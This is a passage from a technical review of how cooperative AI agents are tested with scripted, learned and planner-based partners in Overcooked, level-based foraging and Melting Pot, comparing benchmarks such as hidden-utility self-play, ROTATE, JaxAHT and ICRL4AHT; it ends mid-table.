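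| Thinking time | Tendency to wait after finishing a subtask | 0 to 0.4 |
| Giving way | Chance of stepping aside after a collision | 0 to 1 |
| Efficiency | How closely it keeps to the shortest path | 1 to 20, where 20 is almost perfect |
| Random actions | Chance of a completely random action | 0 |

The researchers first fitted the settings to recordings of people playing, but the resulting partners were too similar. They then spread the values out by hand and played several games with the new partners to check that they still seemed human.

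An evaluator can read these settings and change one at a time, for example to test whether an agent copes with a slower partner. But every version works from the same task list and tries to get soup served, so no setting produces a partner that avoids onions or keeps putting dishes on the counters.

Agents that trained with a varied group of planners usually did no better than agents that trained with one planner, and sometimes did worse. Agents that trained with imitation models of people did better on the whole. Knott and colleagues suggest that the planners differed too much for the agents to learn to play with them all. Larger groups did help, but only slowly, up to the largest they tried, 500 planners.

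### Where test scores and average reward disagreed

Knott and colleagues also calculated a validation reward, the average reward an agent earned with 20 partners it had not trained with. Ten were imitation models and ten were versions of the planner. If this average had ranked agents in the same order as the tests did, the tests would have added little information.

Agents with similar validation rewards can perform very differently on the robustness tests. A planner with settings fitted to people earned a validation reward of 77.7, compared with 71.8 for the best imitation models, but the planner passed 81% of the state robustness tests and the imitation models passed only 21%.

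The measures also gave conflicting results for a training technique called diverse starts. The agent began its practice games from situations recorded when two people played together, instead of always from the standard position. This raised the test scores in almost every comparison, but the validation reward stayed the same for agents that trained with imitation models and fell for those that trained with planners. An evaluator who looked only at reward would have rejected the technique, even though it made the agents more robust.

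In another comparison, agents that trained with ten imitation models and ten planners earned clearly more validation reward than agents that trained with 20 imitation models, but did about as well on the tests. Knott and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the validation partners were also half imitation models and half planners. Validation was therefore a weak held-out test, because it used new partners of the same kinds the agents had trained with.

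The results for each kitchen complicate this explanation. The whole gain came from one of the four, Bottleneck, which has a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time. A matching mix of partners should have helped in the other kitchens too, unless knowing how a partner moves matters much more in a corridor than in an open room.

Knott and colleagues reject the stricter test of pairing each agent with the partner it does worst with, if the search for that partner can choose any behaviour. The search would find the same partner for every agent, one who blocks the serving spot, so the test would reveal nothing about any of them. An agent couldn't train with this partner either, because it would never earn a reward to learn from. Restricting the partner's behaviour avoids this, but the agent may then learn to handle behaviour that real people don't show. Someone therefore has to decide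 which awkward partners are worth testing, and the hand-written tests make those decisions explicit.

### Partners with one fixed habit

Yu and colleagues began with cooks that have preferences of their own, which Knott and colleagues' planner could not represent. One of their kitchens, Distant Tomato, offers two recipes, three onions or three tomatoes. Both soups earn 20 points, but the tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the better choice. A soup that mixes the two earns nothing. When agents practised with copies of themselves in this kitchen, they all learned to make onion soup. An agent that then trained with these onion cooks would put onions into a pot that its partner had begun to fill with tomatoes, and ruin the soup.

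Their method, hidden-utility self-play, creates training partners who want something other than points. Two agents learn together. One receives the game's reward, and the other receives a hidden reward that depends on events in the kitchen:

hidden reward = Σ_k w_k · (1 if event k happens, otherwise 0)

The weights w_k are drawn at random from short lists. In Distant Tomato, for example, picking up a tomato from the dispenser is worth 0, 10 or 20, putting a tomato into a pot is worth −10, 0 or 10, and delivering a soup is worth −10 or 0. The hidden reward may also include the points the game awards.

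Yu and colleagues trained 36 partners in this way and kept the 18 whose behaviour differed most. They added 18 partners that had trained on the game's own reward, and trained the final agent with the combined 36. The agent has a memory of the current game, so it can adjust to its partner. They also prove that some hidden reward exists for any partner that never adapts, but the proof allows any reward function, while the method uses only a short list of events that they chose.

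They then wrote scripted partners for testing. The placement scripts keep putting onions or tomatoes into the pots. Other scripts do this half the time and deliver soup the other half. The counter-filling scripts keep putting onions or dishes on the counters. A scripted partner that cannot follow its habit, such as when every pot is full, walks to a random empty square. The table shows average points per game for the new method and three baselines, which are earlier ways of training an agent with a varied group of partners.

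| Kitchen | Scripted partner's habit | Three baselines | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Places onions | 323.6–334.8 | 376.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Places onions and delivers | 290.0–298.5 | 300.1 |
| Coordination Ring | Fills counters with onions | 109.1–124.0 | 121.2 |
| Coordination Ring | Fills counters with dishes | 94.4–107.3 | 115.4 |
| Counter Circuit | Fills counters with onions | 63.7–88.9 | 107.5 |
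| Counter Circuit | Fills counters with dishes | 53.0–57.2 | 78.5 |
| Distant Tomato | Places tomatoes | 15.6–23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Places tomatoes and delivers | 164.8–180.4 | 234.6 |
| Many Orders | Places tomatoes | 225.8–282.6 | 317.8 |
| Many Orders | Places tomatoes and delivers | 295.7–329.1 | 324.5 |

The new agent had by far its largest lead with the tomato-placing partner in Distant Tomato, where it served about 14 soups per game and the baselines served about one. This pairing accounts for about 60% of the new agent's total lead over the best baseline across the ten pairings in the table. Without it, the new agent would still have led, but by an average of 19 points per pairing instead of 43. In three of the ten pairings, it scored within five points of the best baseline, ahead once and behind twice.

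The researchers also tried a third script in Counter Circuit. This script, which is not in the table, puts onions only on the counter in the middle of the room. The new agent averaged 148 points with it, compared with 111 for the best baseline.

### How new the habits were

The researchers who developed the method also wrote the scripts. They did not train their agent with the scripts, but they did train it with partners rewarded for picking up tomatoes and putting them into pots. The baseline agents had no such partners in training, so the tomato-placing script tests a habit that only the researchers' agent had been prepared for.

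Yu and colleagues checked that the scripts were not just copies of the training partners. They counted how often each kind of event happened when a partner played with the new agent, and used these counts to measure the distance from each partner to the one most like it. The scripts' average distance ranged from 0.72 to 1.90 across the five kitchens, compared with 0.55 to 0.70 for the training partners. The scripts were most unusual in Distant Tomato.

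This rules out near-duplicates of training partners, but the distance depends on how often events happen. A script that places tomatoes far more often than any training partner would count as very different, even if a training partner has the same habit. The test shows that the agent can handle an extreme version of a preference it trained with, but offers less evidence about preferences the researchers did not think of.

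The counter-filling scripts are a somewhat better test of new habits, since the hidden rewards did not include putting things on counters. With these scripts, the method's lead over the best baseline ranged from −3 to 37 points. Even these habits may not have been entirely new, because a partner rewarded for taking dishes from the dispenser has to put each one down before it can take another.

### Sixty volunteers

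Yu and colleagues also tested their agents with 60 volunteers, 12 for each kitchen. More than 90% had never played Overcooked. The researchers slowed the agents to roughly human speed, because people in earlier trials had disliked partners that were too fast for them to contribute much.

In the first stage, the volunteers played freely with all four agents, without a time limit, and ranked them by how helpful they were. They preferred the new agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked one of the baselines higher. In the second stage, each volunteer played 24 games and tried to score as many points as possible. The table shows the average scores over both starting positions.

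| Kitchen | Three baselines | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 324–330 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 181–188 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 109–136 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 322–336 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317–324 | 383 |

The new agent's large lead in Distant Tomato disappeared when it played with people. It had the lowest average score of the four agents, although the differences were small compared with the variation between games. Yu and colleagues had warned that people told to score high may adapt to the agent. The best strategy in this kitchen is to cook onions, and a script that only places tomatoes never switches to it.

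The script was still relevant to play with people, because some volunteers did start tomato soups. The new agent was the only one that ever added a tomato correctly, about 1.4 times per game on average, and it put an onion into a tomato soup about half as often as the baselines did. In their comments, volunteers commonly called it the best partner in this kitchen. The script exposed a real difference between the agents, but its 12-fold gap in points did not carry over to games in which people tried to win.

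Results with the scripts were closer to results with people in Counter Circuit, where the new agent led the best baseline by about 20 points with two of the scripts, 37 with the third and 21 with people. A 20-point lead is one extra soup per game. In Many Orders, the agent led the best baseline by 35 points with one script and trailed it by 5 with the other, but led by 59 with people. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a pot in the middle of the kitchen, from which the new agent took 5.6 soups per game and the baselines only 1.3 to 2.0. None of their scripts specifically tested the use of that pot.

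Another team, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), later repeated part of the comparison in *ZSC-Eval*. People played with five kinds of agent, including one trained by hidden-utility self-play. That agent ranked first in Counter Circuit and third in Coordination Ring, which fits the earlier results with volunteers. The team did not repeat the Distant Tomato test with people.

### What replaced the scripts, and what did not

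Wang and colleagues decided against scripted partners for their own benchmark. They consider scripts repeatable, varied and different from the partners used in training, but laborious to write and hard to extend to complex games. Instead, they used reinforcement learning to train partners that were rewarded for particular events, much as Yu and colleagues had done to make partners for training. In the two kitchens where they made the comparison, the five agents ranked in almost the same order with these partners as with people.

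This saves work, but it worsens the problem of resemblance, because an agent trained by hidden-utility self-play is now tested with partners made in nearly the same way as its training partners. The good match with people's rankings is somewhat reassuring, although it covers only five agents and two kitchens. Wang and colleagues did not include scripts in this comparison, so it can't show whether scripts would have matched people's rankings just as well.

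Their scoring method would also be useful for scripted partners. They divide an agent's score with each partner by the score of an approximate best response to that partner. In Yu and colleagues' results, raw scores with the counter-filling scripts stayed below 150, while scores with an onion-placing partner could exceed 370. In a plain average, a 10% improvement with the onion-placing partner therefore counts more than twice as much as the same percentage improvement with a counter-filling one. Dividing by the best-response score removes this imbalance.

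Learned partners remain common. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses 12 held-out partners chosen from 60 candidates for each kitchen, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses the five original kitchens with imitation models of people. Scripted partners are also still used, both in Overcooked and in the recent suites for ad hoc teamwork. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with four scripted cooks, each of which does only part of the job. They had language models write the training partners as code, without access to the test scripts.

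The table compares their agent with two of the four baselines. One trained with partners that had learned by self-play, and the other, CoMeDi, trained with partners that had learned to be incompatible with one another. The scores include rewards for subtasks, so they cannot be compared with Yu and colleagues' scores.

| Scripted partner | PopGen agent | Self-play baseline | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
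| Loads onions but never starts the pot | 36 | 12 | 11 |
| Loads onions and starts the pot, but never serves | 341 | 242 | 81 |
| Only fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 0 | 141 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 0 | 112 |
| Average | 121 | 63 | 86 |

The self-play baseline averaged 63, but its individual scores show two complete failures and help locate the problem. The first two scripts differ mainly in whether the partner starts the pot, and the baseline's score fell from 242 to 12 when the partner didn't. The researchers found that the partners in its training had mostly fetched the onions, so the agent had seldom needed to do so itself and couldn't cope with a partner that only served.

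The ranking depends heavily on the second script. Without it, CoMeDi would average 88 points and the PopGen agent 47. The scores also varied a lot between training runs, so even the order on the full roster is uncertain. Withholding the scripts from the language models prevented direct copying, but there are few obvious ways to split up kitchen work. The paper's example of a behaviour a language model might suggest, an "onion-to-pot master", sounds much like the first two scripts. Teiletche and colleagues say that a study with people is still needed.

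### Misread partners and unfamiliar kitchens

When an agent fails with a scripted partner, the cause may be the state of the kitchen rather than the partner's behavior. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes people playing with older trained agents in the simplest of the original kitchens. If the person left plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress, even though they could still do every step of the recipe. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting down an onion and picking it up again.

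Gessler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always guess correctly without any agreement with Alice. Agents that learned in pairs still failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the few bulbs his Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

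To test whether the same thing happens in Overcooked, they trained ten agents separately, each by playing with copies of itself, and then tested every pairing. They also trained a second set that began its practice games from a wider range of situations. Ten times during training, they collected these situations by having the agents play games in all possible pairings and saving every tenth state. The agents still practised only with copies of themselves, so they could not learn another agent's habits by training with it.

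| Kitchen | Standard: with copies | Standard: with others | Varied starts: with copies | Varied starts: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Starting from more varied situations more than doubled the cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and almost eliminated the gap in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the difficulty, and that the original Overcooked is not a suitable test of coordination with new partners.

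That conclusion is a little too strong for two of the kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the gap between playing with copies and playing with others fell from 118 points to 71, and in Counter Circuit from 104 to 44. All ten agents drew their starting situations from the same collection, which might have led them to adopt similar strategies. The experiment still shows that agents can get much better at playing with strangers without practising with any.

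The ten agents were all trained, so the result does not directly measure failures with scripted partners, but it does suggest other explanations for those failures. A partner that fills the counters with dishes creates the kind of scene that confused the older agents. Even the failure with tomatoes in Distant Tomato may come from unfamiliar pots rather than a failure to recognise a preference, since the baselines had practised with onion cooks and would rarely have seen a pot with tomatoes in it. An agent could have saved many of those soups with the simple rule of adding more of whatever is already in the pot, without forming any idea of what its partner likes.

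Knott and colleagues' earlier results are consistent with this. Their diverse starting states also exposed agents to more situations without changing their partners, and improved scores on the agent robustness tests as well as the state robustness tests. Some agents that seemed to misjudge their partners had probably just encountered too few kitchen situations in training.

An evaluator can distinguish between the two explanations by recreating the scene without the unusual partner. If an agent fails with the dish-placing script, for example, the evaluator could cover the counters with dishes before the game starts and pair the agent with a familiar partner. If the agent still fails, the script's behaviour was not the main problem. Knott and colleagues already do much of this in their test with an unlikely number of objects on the counters.

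Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which an agent has to learn something from its partner. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and the recipe changes. In one pair of kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe, and the other has to infer it from the ingredients the first puts in the pot. In the simpler kitchen, agents with varied starts scored 170 with copies of themselves and 112 with others. In the larger kitchen, they scored 192 and 60. Familiarity with more situations was therefore not enough to make them work as well with others. A scripted cook that always puts in a correct first ingredient would be a more direct test in these two kitchens than in the original game, because the agent has no other way to find out the recipe.

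## Heuristic teammates in recent ad hoc teamwork suites

Ad hoc teamwork researchers usually call a scripted partner a heuristic teammate. Their recent test suites mix heuristic and learned teammates, and often include a second game, level-based foraging, where teammates are easier to script than in Overcooked.

In level-based foraging, players walk around a grid and collect food. Every player and every food item has a level, and players can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) used a 7×7 grid with two players and three apples. Each apple's level equals the sum of the two players' levels, so both players have to go to the same apple and load it together.

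The six scripted foragers each collect the apples in a fixed order. Suppose a forager starts in row 6, column 6. Apple A is in row 2, column 5, apple B is in row 4, column 2, and apple C is in row 6, column 3.

| Script's rule | Order of apples |
|---|---|
| Row by row | A, B, C |
| Row by row, reversed | C, B, A |
| Column by column | B, C, A |
| Column by column, reversed | A, C, B |
| Nearest to its starting point first | C, A, B |
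| Farthest from its starting point first | B, A, C |

In this example, the six scripts cover every possible order of the three apples. In other arrangements, some of the scripts behave identically. Each apple is the first target of two scripts, so an agent can't identify its teammate from the first apple alone. But an agent should do well with all six if it follows the other player and helps with whichever apple that player stops at. A high score with these scripts is therefore better evidence that an agent can follow a teammate's lead than that it can predict the teammate's plan.

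### Choosing the test teammates

ROTATE is a training method that alternates between improving an agent and creating teammates with which the agent does much worse than a better partner would. To test it, Wang and colleagues assembled 9 to 13 teammates for foraging and for each of the five original Overcooked kitchens. Some were scripts, some had learned by self-play, and others came from BRDiv, a method that rewards teammates for doing well with their own partners and badly with other teammates' partners.

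| Task | Self-play | BRDiv | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-based foraging | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Cramped Room | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Counter Circuit | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Coordination Ring | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Forced Coordination | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The Overcooked scripts come in three types. The onion script puts onions into pots that have room for them, the plate script plates finished soups and delivers them, and the independent script does both jobs. Each has a setting for how likely it is to put whatever it is holding on a nearby counter. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, and the cook on the left has to pass onions and plates across it to the cook on the right, who makes the soup and delivers it. A script on the left would be no help without this setting.

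All the teammates for a task are weighted equally, so scripted teammates account for 46% of the weight in the average in foraging but only 11% in Forced Coordination. An agent that works well with scripts therefore benefits much more in foraging.

The mix is uneven because Wang and colleagues removed some candidates. They trained a best-response partner for each candidate and recorded how well each candidate did with every partner in a table called a cross-play matrix. They dropped any candidate that did about as well with the others' partners as with its own, since playing with it required no special adjustment. For example, they would drop a cook that earned 200 points with its own partner and 190 with the others, but keep one that earned 200 and 60.

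This removes undemanding teammates, but not necessarily near-copies. Two almost identical cooks would do well with each other's partners and badly with everyone else's, so both could pass. The Counter Circuit roster still has three self-play cooks that all walk counterclockwise around the central counter. Removing undemanding teammates also makes the roster harder than a random sample of candidates.

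Wang and colleagues also required each teammate to be competent, meaning that it can earn at least a minimum score with its best possible partner. This excludes Knott and colleagues' cook who blocks the serving spot. In the final Overcooked rosters, even the weakest teammate can earn about 81 points per game, or roughly four soups, with a good partner.

A competent teammate can still be very unforgiving. Wang and colleagues describe a robot cook in a narrow corridor that stops for the rest of the game if its partner comes too close. The robot counts as competent because it can serve plenty of soup with an ideal partner, which keeps its distance. But after one mistake, no partner can earn anything more. Grim trigger would count as competent in the prisoner's dilemma by the same standard.

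### Scores as a share of what was possible

Wang and colleagues score agents as the ZSC-Eval benchmark does, dividing the points earned with each teammate by an estimate of the best-response score. If agent a earns u(a, j) points with teammate j, the best response earns b_j, and there are n teammates, then

normalised average(a) = (1/n) · Σ_j u(a, j) / b_j

In Coordination Ring, the estimated best-response score is 285.9 points with one of the self-play cooks but only 96.9 with the onion script, which leaves all the plating and delivering to its partner.

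| | Points with self-play cook | Points with onion script | Raw average | Share of best with self-play cook | Share of best with onion script | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 200 | 20 | 110.0 | 70% | 21% | 45% |
| Agent B | 130 | 87 | 108.5 | 45% | 90% | 68% |

Agent A has the higher raw average even though it achieves only a fifth of what is possible with the onion script. Agent B is well ahead once the scores are normalised.

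Wang and colleagues' tests had the same winners under raw and normalised averages. By both measures, the ROTATE agent came first in five tasks and lost to the same rival in Asymmetric Advantages.

Normalised scores are only as accurate as the best-response estimates. Wang and colleagues first trained a best response for each teammate, then raised the estimate whenever another partner, including any agent they were testing, did better. A new agent can therefore lower the scores of older ones. For example, if a new agent earned 120 points with the onion script, agent B's share would fall from 90% to 73%. New agents can't lower older scores with the scripted foragers, because a partner that knows a forager's order can collect all the food, which is the maximum.

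### Which agents did well with which teammates

Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with fictitious co-play, among other methods. Fictitious co-play runs self-play many times with different random seeds, saves copies of the players at several stages, and then trains an agent with all of them, about 110 partners per task. This agent did especially well with test teammates that had also learned by self-play. It was weaker with scripted and BRDiv teammates, particularly in Cramped Room and Counter Circuit.

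Wang and colleagues attribute the fictitious co-play agent's strength with self-play teammates to the resemblance between those teammates and its training partners. Ordinary self-play in Counter Circuit produces cooks that carry onions around the counter, but three of the self-play cooks in the test had received extra rewards for passing onions over it. The agent was not especially strong with these three, which supports the explanation. Adding more ordinary self-play cooks to the roster would raise the agent's average without improving the agent.

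In Asymmetric Advantages, the best-performing agent had trained with teammates designed to minimise its score. Each cook in that kitchen can make soup alone, so the agent could learn to manage without help. It did well with the scripted and BRDiv teammates but less well with the more cooperative self-play cooks. In foraging, where no agent can collect food alone, it collected 19% of the food, compared with 89.5% for the ROTATE agent.

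Some pairings also scored well below the averages. In Cramped Room, the ROTATE agent earned only 34% of the best-response score with its worst teammate, though this was still the highest worst-case score of any method in that kitchen.

Part of ROTATE's lead seems to depend on which teammates are used in the test. In Cramped Room, its agent averaged 175 points with the test teammates, while the CoMeDi agent averaged 145. When Wang and colleagues instead paired the agents with a model that imitates people, the CoMeDi agent did slightly better. It reached 86% of the score the model gets with a copy of itself, compared with 84% for ROTATE. In Counter Circuit, ROTATE's lead over two other methods also disappeared with the imitation model. ROTATE still performed well in all five kitchens, while each of the main competing methods performed poorly in at least one.

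### Weighting partners by the worst case

Equal weights are not the only option. As Wang and colleagues describe it, *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, by Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), starts from an existing set of training partners and chooses how often the agent practises with each, based on the agent's worst-case score. In the notation above, the aim is to find

max over agents a of [ min over weights w of Σ_j w_j · u(a, j) ]

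The inner part puts all the weight on the partners with whom the agent scores lowest, and the agent then tries to raise that score. An evaluator could weight a test roster the same way, and the result would be the agent's lowest score with any partner on the roster.

Weighting partners by raw points can put the most weight on the wrong one. An agent in Coordination Ring might earn 97 points with the onion script and 150 with the self-play cook. Its score with the script is lower but can't be improved, whereas with the self-play cook it falls about 136 points short of the best response. Some other methods choose training partners by this shortfall, called regret, and would choose the self-play cook.

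Relying on regret causes problems when two partners require opposite responses and the agent can't tell them apart in time. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two players simultaneously reach for one of two objects each, and succeed only if they choose different ones. If one partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no agent can be sure of succeeding with both. A method that concentrates on such partners could stop the agent from learning anything else. ROTATE uses regret to create new teammates, but the agent then practises with all of them equally often.

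### A shared set of teammates

Results for different methods are hard to compare when each research team makes its own test teammates. *JaxAHT* (2026), a code library from a team that overlaps with ROTATE's, provides a common set of teammates for level-based foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi. The set includes scripted teammates, learned teammates and, for foraging and Overcooked, teammates based on recordings of people. The foraging recordings are new and cover 1,299 games by 180 participants.

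The library also supplies training code, tuned settings for each method and a best-response score for every teammate, which researchers would otherwise have to choose themselves. Different research groups can therefore calculate the same normalised average. The library is fast enough to make many repetitions practical, so researchers can separate a method's quality from the effect of the random seed. Training one method 300 times took 126 minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with an estimated 202 hours for the older code.

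In experiments with the library, no training method was consistently best. Reinforcement learning from scratch often underestimated the best-response score, which makes agents look better than they are. If the estimate is 80 points but the true best is 100, an agent that earns 72 seems to achieve 90% of what is possible instead of 72%. For some of the scripted foragers, the exact best score is known because an ideal partner can be programmed. For the other teammates, the estimate is the highest score that any trained partner achieved.

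Even with a shared roster, test teammates may still resemble training partners. Many of the learned test teammates come from self-play, BRDiv and CoMeDi, which the library also offers for generating training partners. The hand-coded teammates avoid this problem, but anyone can download them and train on them.

### Training with learned partners and testing with scripts

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ICRL4AHT, a suite that trains agents with 80 learned teammates and tests them only with scripted ones. The two agents are in-context learners, meant to adapt to a partner by using the record of their games so far, without further training. Algorithm Distillation learned to predict actions from records of other agents improving with practice, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned to predict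 an expert's next action from examples of play.

The games take place in Gessler and colleagues' OvercookedV2, where cooks have a limited view and recipes change. Cooks lose 20 points for a wrong soup and earn 20 for a correct one. In some kitchens, they can also give up 5 points to press a button that shows the recipe.

Jing and colleagues wrote four families of scripts, ordered by how much of the task each can do alone:

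- Recipe-aware cooks look up the recipe and try to follow it. Jing and colleagues describe them as contributing the least without help.
- Territory cooks keep to one part of the kitchen. Some variants block passages, hoard items, mostly stand still or invade their partner's area.
- Assembly-line cooks either fetch ingredients or plate and deliver soup, though some can switch between these jobs.
- Utility-greedy cooks score eight possible goals, such as fetching a plate, by their value and distance, and pursue the highest-scoring one.

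Each family's score with a partner that acts at random gives a rough idea of how much it can do alone. The table shows these scores and those of the two in-context learners. The middle columns cover four of the six familiar kitchens, and the last column covers a harder one, "test wide", where every family scored zero with the random agent.

| Script family | Random agent, four kitchens | In-context learners, four kitchens | In-context learners, "test wide" |
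|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | −4.6 to 0 | 0 | −18.0 and −23.4 |
| Territory | −5.0 to 0 | 0 | −3.6 and −11.1 |
| Assembly-line | 5.1 to 10.9 | 9.8 to 12.0 | −3.5 and −19.8 |
| Utility-greedy | 35.2 to 40.0 | 40.0 | −6.3 and −9.3 |

Jing and colleagues tested two learners in eight kitchens, including two with unfamiliar layouts. They conclude that the learners often do worse than a random agent and do not adapt to their partners. But if the four script families are weighted equally, the learners scored below the random agent in only 5 of the 16 comparisons.

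In the four kitchens, the scripted cooks seem to have earned nearly all the points. The utility-greedy cooks earned almost 40 points even with a random agent, and this one family contributed 10 of the roughly 13 points in each learner's average. The two learners also had almost identical scores there, as they would if neither had contributed anything. They may have scored slightly higher than the random agent only because they pressed fewer buttons and got in the way less. Jing and colleagues did not include an agent that stands still, which would be a useful comparison.

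A score of zero is also hard to interpret because no best-response scores were estimated for the scripts. Some territory cooks are scripted to obstruct their partners, so even an excellent agent might score poorly with them.

The agents are more clearly to blame for the results in "test wide", but they weren't necessarily less skilled than a random agent. Only wrong deliveries can push a score there below zero, so a team that averages −23.4 must deliver at least one more wrong soup than correct ones per game. The learners could therefore help to make soup, though not the soup that was ordered, whereas a random agent probably never helps to finish one.

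As in Gessler and colleagues' experiments, failures that look like poor coordination may come partly from unfamiliar situations. The learned training partners and the scripts usually chose different actions in more than half of the situations that Jing and colleagues sampled, so the agents would have met many unfamiliar scenes. One of the unfamiliar layouts is a mirror image of a small training kitchen, with the pot and the serving area on opposite sides. The utility-greedy cooks earned 17.9 points there with a random agent but only 3.3 and 2.3 with the two learners. The learners may have been following routines from the training layout and getting in the cooks' way.

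The evidence that the agents failed to adapt is stronger. They played 100 games with each partner, and on average they scored little better in the last 20 games than in the first 20. When Jing and colleagues replaced the scripts with learned teammates that the agents had not played with before, scores in familiar kitchens were somewhat higher, but the agents still hardly improved over time. Unfamiliar scripts therefore can't be the whole explanation. Giving the agents a record of their partner's actions, a longer memory or a larger network did not solve the problem either.

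These results show that the agents made little use of experience with a partner, but most of the scores with scripts are weak evidence of how well the agents cooperated. Best-response scores would show which scripts leave an agent something useful to do.

### Partners with missing skills

A scripted partner that never delivers soup may lack the ability to deliver or just not use it, and the right response can depend on which is true. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, gave each partner an explicit list of skills and used the same planning program to control all the partners. In their version of Overcooked, which has ten skills, one partner can't handle vegetables, another can't cut ingredients or deliver, and a third can't handle plates or deliver. Unlike a script with a fixed job, the planner looks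 for the best way to share the work within these limits.

Because the evaluator knows the partner's true skill list, the evaluator can score what an agent has learned about its partner as well as how many points they earn together. After each task, Tisnikar and colleagues' agent generates many possible skill lists, simulates how the task would have gone with each, and keeps the lists whose simulated results are close to what happened. It then uses its best estimate to plan the next task.

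In household tidying, which had 20 skills, the agent's estimate of its partner's skills was almost completely correct after five tasks. One partner could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, and the other could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. In Overcooked, the agent had about two of the ten skills wrong after five tasks. For the partner that can't pick up lettuce, onions or tomatoes, this is modestly better than assuming it can do everything, which would get three skills wrong if each vegetable counts as one skill.

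The test conditions also favour the agent. The partner knows both players' skills and can overrule the agent when their plans conflict, so the agent always sees games that follow the partner's plan. In the tidying task, the partner initially corrected about 75% of the agent's actions. After several tasks, this fell below 30% with the more capable partner and below 5% with the less capable one. In most other suites, teammates can't overrule the agent, so its mistakes would change the game it is trying to learn from.

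The planner is also more predictable than a person. Tisnikar and colleagues collected 225 Overcooked games from 15 people and found that their play often differed from the single plan the agent simulated for each skill list. The agent could therefore reject a correct list when the person did the task in another reasonable way. Its estimates improved substantially when it compared each game with several different plans.

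## Rule-driven background bots in Melting Pot

Scripting a co-player is harder in Melting Pot than in Overcooked, where a scripted cook can use path-finding code to reach the onions. Melting Pot players see only an image of the squares around them. They can step, turn and fire a beam, but no single action counts as cooperating or defecting. In one game, a player defects by finding and collecting several red objects, then firing the beam at the other player. Tit-for-tat determines when to defect, but not how to carry out these steps.

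Agapiou and colleagues build some of Melting Pot's background bots from two parts. A neural network learns to pursue goals, and a short Python program, the controller, chooses the goal. They call this method Puppet and use it when a single reward can't easily produce the behaviour they want. Many other background bots are trained agents without a controller.

They trained the network inside each game, switching its goal at random intervals and rewarding it for following the current one. The goals correspond to events in the game, such as collecting a certain kind of object. The network learns several ways of acting and blends them according to the goal:

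π(a | x, g) = Σ_z α_z(g) · π_z(a | x)

Here x is the bot's view, g is the goal and a is an action. Each π_z is one way of acting, and the weights α_z(g) add up to 1. The network learns these weights too, so nobody decides in advance which way of acting suits which goal.

The controller is a list of rules of the form "if this event happens, pursue that goal", so a person has written the bot's strategy but not its movements. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Melting Pot Contest* that the game's events contain information about other players that an agent under test cannot see.

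### Tit-for-tat, meeting by meeting

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma "in the matrix", two players walk around collecting green objects, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with its beam, both receive rewards according to the usual matrix of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The game then removes both players for five steps and resets their collections to one object of each colour.

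A player's move is a mixture that depends on what it has collected. If a fraction p of its objects are green and a fraction q of the other player's are, it earns

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose both players always collect five objects of their chosen colour before meeting. A cooperator then has six green objects and one red, so it cooperates with a weight of 6/7. A defector cooperates with a weight of 1/7. The table shows four meetings between a tit-for-tat bot and an agent that defects once.

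| Meeting | Bot's goal | Agent collects | Bot's points | Agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green, as its opening choice | Green | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| 2 | Green, because the agent cooperated | Red | 0.59 | 4.16 |
| 3 | Red, because the agent defected | Green | 4.16 | 0.59 |
| 4 | Green, because the agent cooperated | Green | 2.84 | 2.84 |

The bot can also make mistakes. If it picks up two red objects on its way to meeting 4, it cooperates with a weight of only 2/3, and the agent earns 2.24 points instead of 2.84. The controller had still chosen cooperation as the bot's goal, but the agent could mistake the result for a partial defection. If the agent retaliates, the pair can fall into the alternating defections that noise caused in Axelrod's tournaments. The controller has a similar problem, since it must classify the agent's mixed collection as either cooperation or defection.

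### What the prisoner's dilemma bots test

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent with these bots in *Hypothetical Minds*. The agent writes down guesses about its co-player's strategy, uses each guess to predict the co-player's next choice, and relies on the guesses that predict well. It receives a text description of its surroundings, and path-finding code carries out its plans. The table compares its average score over five games with those of three simpler language-model agents and OPRE, a reinforcement-learning agent that Agapiou and colleagues had trained for a billion steps.

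| Bot's rule | What a good agent should do | Hypothetical Minds | Three simpler agents | OPRE |
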